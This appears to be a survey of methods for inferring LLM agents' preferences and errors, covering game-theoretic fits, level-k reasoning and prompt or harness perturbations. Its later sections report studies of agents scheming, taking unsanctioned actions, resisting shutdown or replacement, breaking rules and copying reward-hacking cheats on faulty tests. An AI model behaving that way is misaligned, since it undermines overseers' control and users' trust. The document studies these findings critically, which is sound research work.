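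Inverse game theory infers players' utilities from their actions, using an assumption about how the players respond to one another. A common assumption is that they are in equilibrium, where each player does the best it can given what the others do. LLMs make too many mistakes for that assumption to be safe, so Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, fit an agent's preferences and errors together. In their games, the agent only reads the rules and picks a number, which is much simpler than working with tools.

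### The Preference-Behavior Model

The agent plays with one partner. A game produces earnings X for the agent, earnings Y for the partner and an environmental outcome E, which nobody is paid for. The agent's utility is

U = [θ_m × ((1 − θ_a) × X + θ_a × Y) − θ_eq × |X − Y| + θ_env × E] / 10

Here θ_m is the weight on money, and θ_a is the share of that weight that goes to the partner's earnings, so an agent with θ_a = 0 is selfish about money. The agent dislikes a gap between the two players' earnings if θ_eq is positive and likes one if it is negative. θ_env is the weight on the environment. The absolute values of θ_m, θ_eq and θ_env add up to one, which fixes the scale of the utilities so that β has a definite meaning. Dividing by 10, the number of tokens each player gets per round, only sets the units.

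Five more parameters describe how the agent gets from its utility to a choice. The discount factor δ reduces the weight of gains and losses in later rounds. The one-step weight ω is the probability that the agent ignores later rounds in a given decision. Decision precision is the β of the Boltzmann rule. The repetition bias b makes the agent more likely to repeat its last action, or less likely if b is negative. Setting b = 1 multiplies the odds of repeating it by 2.7. The lapse rate ε is the probability that the agent picks an action at random. Unlike Boltzmann errors, lapses don't become rarer when they would lose the agent more utility.

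To combine these, the model first computes one set of probabilities for an agent that plans to the end of the game and another for an agent that looks only at the current round:

p(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a) + b × [1 if a repeats the last action, otherwise 0])

In p_full, Q includes the discounted value of later rounds, and in p_one it doesn't. With n available actions, the probability of an action is

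P(a | s) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × p_full(a | s) + ω × p_one(a | s)] + ε / n

Bayes' rule then gives a joint posterior over the preferences and the error parameters, as in Bayesian IRL.

### Two explanations of one low contribution

Abels and colleagues note that a low contribution to a shared fund can come from caring little about the partner or from limited planning. In a simplified two-round game that illustrates this, each token an agent contributes returns 0.6 to the agent and gives 0.6 to its partner. The agent can contribute all 10 of its tokens in round one or none. In round two, the partner contributes half of what the agent contributed in round one.

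Contributing costs the agent 4 tokens now and returns 3 in round two. It gives the partner 6 now and costs the partner 2 in round two. A selfish agent that plans ahead loses 1 token overall, so it should keep its tokens. An agent that weights its own earnings at 0.7 and its partner's at 0.3 gains 0.7 × (−4 + 3) + 0.3 × (6 − 2) = 0.5, so it should contribute. But if that agent looks only at the current round, it sees a loss of 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1, the same as the selfish agent. With β = 20, both contribute with probability 0.12. Seeing an agent keep its tokens is therefore no evidence of which of the two it is.

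The observer can tell the agents apart by changing the game. The table gives each agent's probability of contributing in the original game, in a one-round game where contributors get back 0.8 per token, and in a two-round game where the partner matches the whole contribution.

| Agent | Partner matches half | One round, higher return | Partner matches in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, plans ahead | 12% | 2% | 98% |
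| Partly altruistic, looks only at the current round | 12% | 69% | 12% |

If the games don't distinguish between the explanations, the observer's choice between them depends on the prior. The prior in the Preference-Behavior Model puts one-step planning at only a fifth of decisions, so an observer using it would lean towards calling the agent selfish.

### Three social dilemmas

Abels and colleagues used three games and varied the number of rounds, the returns and the partner's rule. In the public goods game, each token a player contributes returns part of its value to that player and another part to the partner. In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose some of the tokens they kept if their joint contribution falls short of a threshold. In the common-pool dilemma, they draw on a shared stock that regrows and can collapse. Games last one to five rounds, and in each round both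 players choose a number from 0 to 10. The partner is a script, and the prompt tells the agent which rule the script follows, so there is little doubt about what the agent expects the partner to do.

Three open-weight language models of about 30 billion parameters (Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8) played 500 scenarios of each game. They played without a persona and under 24 persona prompts, such as one describing somebody who cares only about the environment. The researchers repeated 100 of the scenarios ten times to see how much the choices varied. They then fitted the model to three-quarters of the scenarios and predicted choices in the rest, keeping all repetitions of a scenario on the same side of the split.

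The table compares the full model with four reduced ones on these held-out choices. "Intended" preferences are the weights the researchers had in mind when they wrote a persona.

| Preferences in the reduced model | Errors in the reduced model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | None | Full model generally better on all measures |
| Intended | All five fitted | Full model better on every measure in every game, by less |
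| Intended | Only β fitted | Full model better on every measure in every game |
| Fitted | None | Full model better on all measures |

The measures include log loss, accuracy and calibration error, so the full model's forecasts were more often right and better calibrated. The differences in the second and third rows were statistically significant throughout.

Almost any allowance for error would improve on the reduced models without errors, though, because they have β = 10,000. If an agent in one of these models cares only about its own earnings and makes a choice that costs it one token, the log loss for that choice is about 1,000, compared with 2.4 for guessing uniformly among the eleven numbers.

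The models with intended preferences are at a disadvantage for a different reason. The researchers started from weights, such as one-third each for money, equality and the environment, and wrote personas that describe these priorities without giving the numbers. An agent could follow its persona faithfully and still use different weights, in which case fitted weights would predict its behaviour better than the intended ones.

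None of the four reduced models includes only fitted preferences and β, which would have been the most informative comparison. Without it, we can't tell whether discounting, one-step planning, repetition and lapses improved the forecasts once the preferences and β were free to vary. A forecast based on how often the agent chose each number would also have been a useful baseline, since it doesn't assume the agent has a goal.

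### Recovering the persona's goals

The personas make it possible to check the inferred goals as well as the predicted actions. The correlation between inferred and intended weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma. The model separated extreme personas well. The average inferred share was 0.93 when the persona gave all of the money weight to the partner and 0.05 when it gave none. The model was poor at finer distinctions, estimating 0.47 and 0.48 for intended money weights of one-third and one-half.

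The fit can miss an agent's goal, as it did for the persona that cared only about the environment. This persona's inferred environmental weight was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma. An observer who saw only the common-pool games would have concluded that other things mattered more to this agent. One possible reason is that the agent misjudged how extraction affects the stock, since the common-pool dilemma has the most complicated rules of the three games. The Preference-Behavior Model has no parameter for misunderstanding the rules, so such a mistake would show up in its other parameters, including the preferences.

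### Preference tests against play

The researchers also gave the models 15 preference tests, ten of them established instruments from research on people. In some, an agent divided money between itself and a passive recipient, or chose between keeping tokens and funding an environmental cause. With no persona, all three models valued their own and the other person's earnings about equally in the tests, but the weight on the partner's earnings inferred from the games was close to zero. The environmental weights were also lower in the games.

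Abels and colleagues then used the preferences from the tests to predict play in the final round. In every game, all three models earned more for themselves than predicted. A short planning horizon can't explain this gap, because there are no later rounds to plan for.

The models may have been consistent, because the two settings differ in who benefits. The game's partner is a script with a published rule, and its environmental outcome is a number in an invented scenario. An agent could care about a charity's income but not a script's. Still, forecasts of the games based on the tests would have been wrong. When a persona specified the priorities, the tests did better, and the weights inferred from them correlated at 0.83 with the intended ones.

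### Transfer between games

The researchers fitted preferences and error parameters in one game and used them, without refitting, to predict choices in the other two. These predictions had lower log loss in every transfer than those of an optimal planner with the persona's intended preferences. The researchers attribute this mainly to the planner's extreme confidence. The transferred model was also more accurate, except in transfers to the common-pool dilemma for Qwen and from the common-pool dilemma to the public goods game for Muse. Its calibration was better in every transfer except from the common-pool dilemma to the public goods game.

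The collective-risk dilemma was the best source of forecasts for the other two games. It combines a personal cost of contributing with a threshold that protects both players, so it shares something with each game.

This is good evidence that the fitted model captures more than behaviour specific to one game. But the games are fairly similar, since all three require a number from 0 to 10, describe a community project and use a scripted partner. The researchers also tried only one wording of each game and persona. And they transferred preferences and error parameters together, so we can't tell which of them accounts for the result. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala, 2026) argues that results on fixed games don't support confident forecasts about the messier settings where people deploy agents, and proposes testing models on many automatically generated games instead.

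### Quantal response

When the other player isn't scripted, the observer also has to model what each player expects the others to do. Quantal response equilibrium does this by assuming that every player follows a Boltzmann rule and values each action according to how the others actually play, including their mistakes. The rationality parameter, usually called λ in this model, corresponds to β.

In *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) estimated λ for seven language models that played against each other and against copies of themselves. In a bluffing game, the estimates ranged from 0.05 to 0.61, while published estimates for people in similar games are around 2. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the estimates were about 0.01 for every model except Kimi K2, whose estimate was 1.10. The researchers suspect that λ is hard to estimate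 because the models played near equilibrium, where the options are worth almost the same, so any λ fits about equally well.

That could explain the bluffing game, but not the prisoner's dilemma. The equilibrium there is to defect in every round, but the models cooperated in about 70% of rounds. The fit treats each round as a separate game, in which defecting always gives the higher payoff, so with λ at zero or above it can't give cooperation a probability greater than one-half. A player that cooperates 70% of the time therefore gets λ = 0, which means random play, even if it cooperates because it expects its partner to do the same. Forecasts from that fit would have a log loss of 0.69, compared with 0.61 for forecasts that just used the frequency of cooperation.

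The same calculation implies that Kimi K2, with λ = 1.10, cooperated in only about 10% to 25% of rounds under the payoffs that Pechon-Elkins and Chun give. This conflicts with their suggestion that its step-by-step reasoning helped it to sustain cooperation. Its higher "rationality" would instead mean that it defected more, because the fitted model ignores future rounds and so counts defection as rational.

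The estimates of λ also changed between versions of a model. DeepSeek's rose from about 0.2 in V3 to 0.7 in V3.2, so an observer would have to refit λ for each release.

### How deeply an agent reasons about its opponent

The Preference-Behavior Model takes the agent's expectations as given and estimates its preferences. Level-k models instead assume that players want to maximise their payoff, and estimate how many steps of reasoning they take about one another. A level-0 player doesn't think about its opponent, and a player at each higher level responds to a player one level below. Abels and colleagues report that Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Nash Trap*, used choices in simple matrix games to infer what LLMs assume about their opponents' reasoning.

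In many games, different depths of reasoning lead to the same action. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of two players who each claim part of a pool of items and get nothing if their claims overlap. If level 0 claims some bundle, level 1 claims everything else, and level 2 responds by claiming the original bundle, which makes it indistinguishable from level 0.

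They therefore built games in which every depth up to at least nine has its own action. In one, each player requests an amount from 50 to 70 and receives it, plus a bonus of 24 for asking exactly 2 less than the opponent. Level 0 asks for 70, level 1 for 68, level 2 for 66, and level 10 for 50. (A smaller bonus for asking 1 less doesn't change these answers.)

The researchers first described the opponent's level in the prompt. Across the four games, Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose exactly the right action in 71% to 93% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41% to 54%, but it was within one level of the right action in at least 91%. It computed each response correctly, but beyond level 4 it usually stopped one step too soon. A model with Boltzmann noise would treat these errors as random, whereas an observer who had noticed the missing step could predict most of Sonnet's moves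 exactly.

In a second version, the models had to call a tool that returned 30 of the opponent's past moves and work out the level from those. This is a little closer to what a tool-using agent does. Accuracy was still 81% to 91% in the request game, but only 55% to 66% in a five-player game, 10% to 18% in an auction and at most 2.5% in a bargaining game. Someone who judged a model by its skill in the request game would have greatly overestimated its skill in the bargaining game. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) similarly found that models could draw each inference about an opponent separately but failed when they had to combine them.

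These results also make it doubtful that a model has one fixed depth of reasoning. *CHBench* (2025) reports consistent levels for six models across different opponents, but the models Zhang and Sarkar tested changed their depth when the description of the opponent changed. A sensible player should adjust in this way, because playing at great depth is a mistake against an opponent who reasons only a step or two, as *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (2025) points out. A shallow move may therefore come from an accurate belief about the opponent.

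### Models of human teaching and politeness

Cognitive scientists model how people take others into account, and these models can be fitted to LLMs in the same way. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) had LLMs teach a simulated learner to collect points on a map. The learner knew only some of the connections between places and took the best route it knew. The teacher saw the whole map and the learner's route, and could reveal one connection.

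A Bayes-optimal teacher uses inverse planning to infer which connections the learner doesn't know, then reveals the one that should help most. A cruder teacher reveals a connection between high-scoring places, regardless of what the learner did. The researchers fitted these and several other models to each LLM's choices over 40 trials. The Bayes-optimal model best explained the choices of most LLMs, while o3-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a mixture of strategies.

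The researchers compared the models by how well they fitted choices already made, with a penalty for extra parameters, so the comparison doesn't test predictions of held-out choices. The Bayes-optimal teacher also fitted better on maps where the crude rule leads to a clearly worse choice. This is stronger evidence because the two models make different predictions on those maps.

Another result fits the Bayes-optimal account less well. Before some practice trials, the researchers asked the LLMs to mark three connections that the learner probably didn't know. People who did this taught better afterwards. The LLMs marked sensible connections, but their teaching didn't reliably improve and sometimes got worse. Many already taught nearly optimally, so they had little room to improve. But a teacher that chooses what to teach by inferring what the learner knows shouldn't do worse after making that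 inference explicitly.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied polite speech in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*. A speaker privately gives someone's cake one to five stars, and the LLM chooses what the speaker would say from eight phrases such as "not amazing". The fitted model follows a Boltzmann rule, and the inferred preferences are its weights on three utilities: conveying the true rating, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a certain balance between honesty and kindness.

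When a prompt asked the LLM to be informative or kind, the weights moved in the expected direction, and further than people's did. Models that reasoned before answering put more weight on being informative. On held-out data, the fitted weights had a mean squared error of 0.03, against 0.06 for randomly drawn weights. The fitted weights therefore have some predictive value, but random weights are easy to beat, and a simple count of which phrases the LLM used for each rating might have predicted just as well.

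### Bounded rationality or misfit

An error parameter can describe a real limit of the agent, or it can compensate for flaws elsewhere in the model. In the prisoner's dilemma, λ compensated for such flaws. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting preferences and errors jointly doesn't guarantee a unique way to separate them. Some of their parameters overlap by construction, since an agent with δ = 0 plans the same way as one with ω = 1.

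Better prediction on held-out scenarios shows that the parameters capture something regular, but not that they measure what their names suggest. Suppose an agent contributes 5 tokens in a tenth of all rounds because that seems fair. A lapse rate would partly account for those rounds and might improve the forecasts, although the agent never chose at random. The repeated scenarios could reveal this, because real lapses should be spread evenly over all eleven possible contributions, including the worst ones, whereas these choices would be concentrated at 5.

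Each of the other parameters also gives a prediction that a tester can check by changing one thing. If the partner always contributes the same amount, the agent's previous choice barely affects its best next move. A tester could restart the agent with an edited record of that choice, and a real repetition bias would shift the agent's next choice towards the edited one. Raising all the payoffs tenfold should nearly eliminate Boltzmann errors that lose a meaningful amount of payoff, but leave lapses as common as before. In the example with half matching, it would reduce the chance of contributing from 12% to almost zero.

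Giving the agent more time to reason is a useful test of planning. A partly altruistic agent that had considered only the current round should contribute more once it looks further ahead, while a selfish one should still keep its tokens. In the model, ω should fall and the preferences should stay the same. Existing results suggest that this won't always happen. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the 70-billion-parameter Llama model always cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma when it answered directly, but almost never did after reasoning step by step. The study attributes the cooperation to how the prompt presents the game rather than to its payoffs. Fitting altruism to the direct answers would therefore have mistaken a reaction to the presentation for concern about the other player.

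The error parameters should also carry over between personas. Telling a model to care about the environment changes its goal, but there is no obvious reason it should change how far ahead the model can plan. To test this, an observer could estimate the error parameters from half of the personas, fit only preferences to a few games played by each of the others, and use both to predict the rest of those personas' games. If the shared error parameters predicted about as well as ones fitted to each persona separately, they would probably reflect limits of the language model. If they predicted much worse, they were probably compensating for mistakes in the utility function. Abels and colleagues have already recorded the data needed for this test, in games with 24 personas.

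## Experiments that change the prompt, the tools or the setting

If a goal explains an agent's behaviour, changes unrelated to the goal should not affect that behaviour, and relevant changes should shift it in the direction you would expect from the goal. For example, renaming the booking agent's search tool should not affect which flight it buys, but moving the meeting two hours earlier should. If the direct flight becomes more expensive, the agent should never become more likely to book it.

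Some agents have already failed tests of this kind. Some went out of their way to get a useless key, and others made medical decisions that implied a different view of how bad the possible outcomes were once the prompt contained a probability. Larger experiments vary many features of a situation. They often put an agent in an invented workplace and count how often it does something its users would object to, so their results concern misbehaviour more than ordinary work.

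### Twelve factors in eleven environments

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 environments in which a language model works in a role such as email assistant, spam filter or security analyst. Each environment gives the model an opportunity for "unsanctioned" behaviour, meaning that it acts on its own in a way people would disapprove of. For instance, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages can hold back one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. A second language model judged whether unsanctioned behaviour had occurred.

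The researchers varied twelve factors. They called six of them strategic because these affect how useful the unsanctioned action would be to an agent with its own aims.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the prompt gives the model a goal | Instructions about avoiding misaligned behaviour |
| Whether the model's goal conflicts with people's goals | Instructions to act independently or consult people |
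| Whether the model faces replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether the unsanctioned action would work | Date of the scenario |
| Whether its reasoning is private | Name of the tag that marks its reasoning |

They chose the value of each factor at random, independently of the others, and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. They then fitted a Bayesian logistic regression:

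P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁ + … + c₁₂)))

Here b sets the base rate for one model in one environment, and each c is the effect of one factor's value. Changing a factor multiplies the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by the exponential of the change in c. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 5% to 9.5% and a rate of 50% to 67%.

The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, making its goal conflict with people's, telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult. In separate fits for each model in each environment, clear effects of a stated goal or a goal conflict were in the expected direction 92% of the time. Threats and private reasoning had less consistent effects, and the effects of oversight were even less consistent.

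To compare the two groups of factors, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how much each improved the fit over a regression with only the base rates. If strategic factors alone improve the log-likelihood by S, non-strategic factors alone by N and all twelve by T, the strategic share is

(S + (T − N)) / 2T

The strategic share averages what the strategic factors add by themselves and what they add to the other factors. With S = 60, N = 50 and T = 100, the share is 55%. Across the 17 models with enough data, strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of the explained part, and the share was between 30% and 70% for most models. It showed no clear trend with capability.

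The calculation divides up only what the twelve factors explain, and it measures fit rather than held-out prediction, so it doesn't show that the models were half rational. Non-strategic factors can also be relevant to the agent's goal. An agent that wants to do what its users ask should respond to an instruction to consult them, and instructions of this sort had some of the largest effects in the non-strategic group. The name of the reasoning tag, which should be irrelevant to almost any goal, had very little effect. Irrelevant material had a larger effect, but it increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and made almost no difference in Google's.

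Changing whether the action would work had only small effects, which is harder to reconcile with the models having a goal. If a model fails to send an email because its goal is for a purchase to go ahead, its behaviour should depend on whether the recipient will hear the same argument at a meeting that afternoon. The models may have been reacting to a vivid conflict in the story without working out the consequences. But the prompts described conflicts over several paragraphs and often gave only a subtle clue about whether an action would work, so the models may have missed the clue.

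A goal model also predicts, more specifically, that the action's chance of working should matter mainly when there is a conflict, because an agent with no objection to the purchase has no reason to withhold the email, whatever that chance is. The regression can't test this because it assumes each factor has the same effect whatever the values of the others.

The first versions of the environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so Järviniemi and colleagues revised them until some appeared. They tried each revision on random combinations of factors, which makes comparisons between factors fairer but doesn't make the situations typical. Some models also noted that they were probably in a test. A model's results can also depend on a single environment, as with GPT-5, whose 678 unsanctioned actions all came from a summarising task. The researchers think confusion explains some of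 these cases.

### Adding a goal, a threat or a fine

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested how a long-term goal and a threat separately affect "scheming", in which an agent covertly pursues a goal at odds with its task. With neither in the prompt, a judge model labelled 22% to 32% of runs as scheming. Adding a goal, such as ensuring the agent's continued deployment, raised this to between 74% and 81% in the four models with published figures. Adding only a threat raised it by 2 to 8.5 percentage points.

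The rates themselves are unreliable. When the researchers checked the judge against human labels, its accuracy and precision were both 83% and it missed no scheming run, which is possible only if it labelled every run in that sample as scheming. They also kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed when the prompt included a goal, so removing the goal would lower the rate somewhat even if goals had no effect. But adding a goal raised the rate by around 50 points, which is probably too much for this selection to explain entirely, and it can't explain why threats had so little effect. The agents seem to have pursued goals that the prompt gave them, and there is little sign that they had a wish to survive that a threat could activate.

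Hopman and colleagues also varied such conditions separately, with less consistent results. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *SurvAIval* that, for one model and prompt, removing a threat of deletion nearly eliminated scheming, as expected of an agent with a survival goal. But telling the agent that the user would read its spreadsheet later raised scheming by up to 25 percentage points, whereas an agent that wanted to avoid detection should have become more careful.

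*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) ran a simpler test, asking twelve models to choose a supplier for a company. An environmental rule required a certified supplier, and the cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. Some prompts also mentioned a $2,400 fine and a low chance of an audit. A fine is one more reason to comply, so mentioning it should not lower compliance in a rational agent, whether the agent cares about the law, money or both. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% in Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% in Gemma 4, while five models stayed at 100%.

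When the prompt called the rule optional but warned of a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, Gemini chose the certified supplier only 18% of the time, even though the risk of a fine made it the cheaper choice on average. This suggests that Gemini had not simply switched to minimising cost either. The certified supplier also took five days longer to deliver, which may have made Gemini less likely to choose it.

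### Rewording the task and changing the tools

In ordinary tasks, paraphrasing is the obvious example of a change that should not affect an agent's behaviour. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) reworded or reformatted questions about mathematics and general knowledge. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the agents' answers about 20 percentage points more often than new layouts, reordered sentences or irrelevant additions did. In a follow-up with another model, rewording left the first action stable, but the written reasoning diverged from the second step onwards, so checking only the first tool call would have missed the effect. One small language model wrote the paraphrases and another checked them, so some may have slightly changed the question.

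Some differences in prompt wording should change an agent's behaviour. *The Troy Moment* (2026) compared two prompts for tasks that it describes as impossible for agents to complete honestly. Both prompts offered the same seven actions, but only one told the agent to stop if the tests were logically flawed. Anthropic's model Fable tended to stop at once under that prompt, but usually alerted a person first under the other. An agent that follows instructions would do the same, because the other prompt left the choice open.

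Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, altered one input at a time in 50 professional and software tasks while keeping the goal unchanged and achievable. All ten models did worse, losing on average 22% of their score on one benchmark and 26% on the other. Many of the alterations removed information or made it false, which can make even a perfectly rational agent fail. Irrelevant additions test rationality more directly, and on the professional tasks they lowered scores more than missing or false information did.

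Rewriting a tool's description reduced success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. Calls to a tool with a false description still run without an error, so nothing alerts the agent. An observer who saw only these calls could easily infer the wrong goal. Reading the same description as the agent would let the observer explain the calls by the agent's false belief about the tool.

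Changing the harness usually changes several things at once. As *MedicalHarness* (2026) points out, a harness controls what the model sees and how its actions are executed, so even an agent with a fixed goal may act differently in a new harness.

Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, ran four models in five harnesses on a simulated bank, keeping the tasks and rules the same. Averaged over the models, the share of cases handled correctly ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1% across harnesses. For one model it ranged from 82.1%, when the agent had to search for the bank's policy, to 93.6%, when a second copy of the model reviewed its actions. There was suggestive but not conclusive evidence that the harness affected some models more than others.

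Many failures had the same cause in every harness. The models often allowed customers to withdraw from loans after the deadline, apparently because they miscounted the days. An inverse planner that assumed the models counted correctly might infer that they valued pleasing customers more than following the rules. Giving the agent a date calculator would distinguish between these explanations.

Changing the harness can alter an agent's behaviour with little effect on its success rate. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that the task explained 32% of the variance in whether coding runs succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Yet Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, so an observer who inferred a preference for short work from the first would have made poor forecasts for the second. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found small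 differences in success between three harnesses, but the pattern of failures varied with the harness rather than the model.

### The dispute over shutdown resistance

Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, gave models maths problems, which they had to request one at a time. Partway through, a notice warned that the next request would shut the model down. Some models interfered with the shutdown and continued. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable of the thirteen models resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

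One explanation is that these models act to preserve themselves. Another is that they were trying to finish the problems, as the user had asked, and had not been told which instruction took priority. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tests these explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment. A run counted as compliant only if Gemini immediately requested the next problem. Gemini complied in 7% of runs without advance instructions about shutdown, and in 84% when the prompt said to allow shutdown. The researchers then made three further changes, with 1,000 runs of each.

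| Change | Prediction if the agent wants to survive | Prediction if it wants to finish the task | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt gives shutdown priority over the problems | Some resistance remains | Resistance stops | 100% |
| Prompt also says the model will be wiped and replaced | Resistance increases | No change | 100% |
| Shutdown request comes after the problems are finished | Resistance remains | No resistance | 100% |

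OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time. These results strongly favour the second explanation in this environment, but they don't exclude a weak preference for survival. The researchers mentioned wiping the model only in prompts that already gave shutdown priority, where such a preference may have been too weak to override the instruction. It would have been easier to detect if they had also mentioned wiping in the prompt that produced 84% compliance. Zhang and colleagues report that in Palisade's experiments, telling models they would never run again modestly increased resistance among those that already resisted.

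Clearer wording also worked less well in Palisade's follow-up. Thorstad reports that an instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Giving shutdown priority over every other instruction reduced Grok 4's resistance to 2%. Google DeepMind's researchers found Palisade's clarified prompts less effective than their own prompts when they tested them in their own environment. An observer would therefore have needed to know the exact wording to forecast the rate of resistance.

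In the online discussion of the DeepMind results, one commenter objected that the agents may still have reasoned that staying on would help them finish the task, but given explicit instructions more weight. One of the researchers replied that this is narrow reasoning about one task and is not evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation. Both accounts predict that agents will comply when the instructions are clear. Their predictions could differ when an agent has no unfinished task and no instruction about shutdown.

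SurvAIval provides newer evidence that an agent's own fate may affect its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues had a simulated person ask tool-using agents to make decisions about themselves, such as whether to hand their work to a replacement. In 26% of episodes, the 15 models acted to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome the person needed. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agents blocked the outcome in 24% of episodes when they faced deletion, compared with 12% when they faced restriction.

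A survival goal predicts this drop, but so does caution about irreversible steps, which would also make an agent hesitate to delete somebody else's program. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) similarly concluded that the evidence from two earlier studies couldn't distinguish self-preservation from simpler patterns that the scenarios triggered.

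### Cheating after a teammate cheats

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Sumer Vaid (2026) describes experiments that changed what an agent knew about its teammates. Agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. The table gives results from several of the experiments, all with the model GPT-5.6-luna.

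| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| The task and a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat after review by another AI, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

Someone who had only watched the agents work alone would have inferred that they cared about the rule. A Boltzmann model fitted to those runs, with β = 1, assigns obeying the rule about 2.6 points more utility than cheating. If the rule and the agent's goal stay the same, the model still predicts a 7% cheating rate after a teammate cheats. The actual rate was 96%, so the prediction has a log loss of about 2.6, compared with 0.69 for a prediction of 50%.

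A different fixed goal explains the results better. If the agents mainly wanted the system to accept their work and didn't know whether a cheat would pass, they could learn from an accepted cheat that it works. This explains why the sentence about acceptance had such a large effect by itself, and why reversing the acceptance reduced copying. It doesn't easily explain why a third of the agents cheated after seeing a cheat that had almost always led to rejection. Vaid suggests that agents may also learn a method from the record, since a teammate's code shows how to pass a test that correct code fails.

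The size of the effect also depended on the model and the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat, so a forecast that it would follow the rule was correct every time. In networks of 256 GPT-5.6-luna agents, cheating spread to 30% of agents on one problem when honest agents stayed silent, but on a second problem none of 3,055 agents cheated.

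### When the prompt counts as information

A defender of goal models can reply that agents are right to respond to their prompts. A request for "a cheap trip" and one for "a trip" contain different information about the user, so an agent that wants to help should book different flights. Even a change that seems neutral may be informative. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, an agent that knew nothing about the penalty might have assumed it was severe, and learned from the $2,400 figure that it wasn't. Stating the fine would then have lowered the penalty the agent expected for breaking the rule.

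This reply is often reasonable, and it can be tested. If the agent had overestimated the penalty, its estimate should fall when it sees the figure. Compliance should also stay the same between two prompts that both state the penalty and differ only in how they present it. Finding such comparisons takes care. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, an online account of investigations into models' motives, recommends changing the prompt as the most effective way to test an explanation, but warns that it is hard to know what an edit has changed.

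The goal model becomes untestable when the observer can choose a new goal or belief for every prompt after seeing what the agent does. If the booking agent buys the direct flight under one wording and the connection under another, the observer can always say that the first wording made it value time and the second made it value money. In Järviniemi and colleagues' email environments, the twelve factors allow more than seven million combinations. Unlike a model with a separate goal for each combination, their regression describes them all with 53 weights and a base rate, so its predictions can be wrong for combinations that weren't used to fit it.

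An observer who thinks a prompt has changed an agent's goal or beliefs should therefore use that change to predict some other behaviour. If the word "cheap" made the booking agent more careful with money, the agent should also choose a cheaper hotel. If an accepted cheat taught Vaid's agents that nobody enforced the rule, they should have been more willing to cheat on a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared without the conversation.

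## Repeated runs and long tasks

Suppose the booking agent buys the direct flight in one run and the connecting one in the next, with the same prompt, tools and fares. An observer who saw only one of these runs would be too sure of the agent's preferences.

### Where the differences come from

Sampling is the obvious source of variation between runs. Setting the temperature to zero makes the program always take the most probable token, but in practice runs can still differ. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how they batch requests, and this can decide which of two nearly tied tokens comes out ahead. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two harnesses on 500 software tasks. They ran each combination ten times at the model's usual temperature and ten times at zero, for 60,000 runs in total.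 The share of tasks an agent solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between repeats, and a temperature of zero didn't reliably narrow the range. For one of the agents, two runs typically diverged at the 5th token at the usual temperature and at the 56th at zero.

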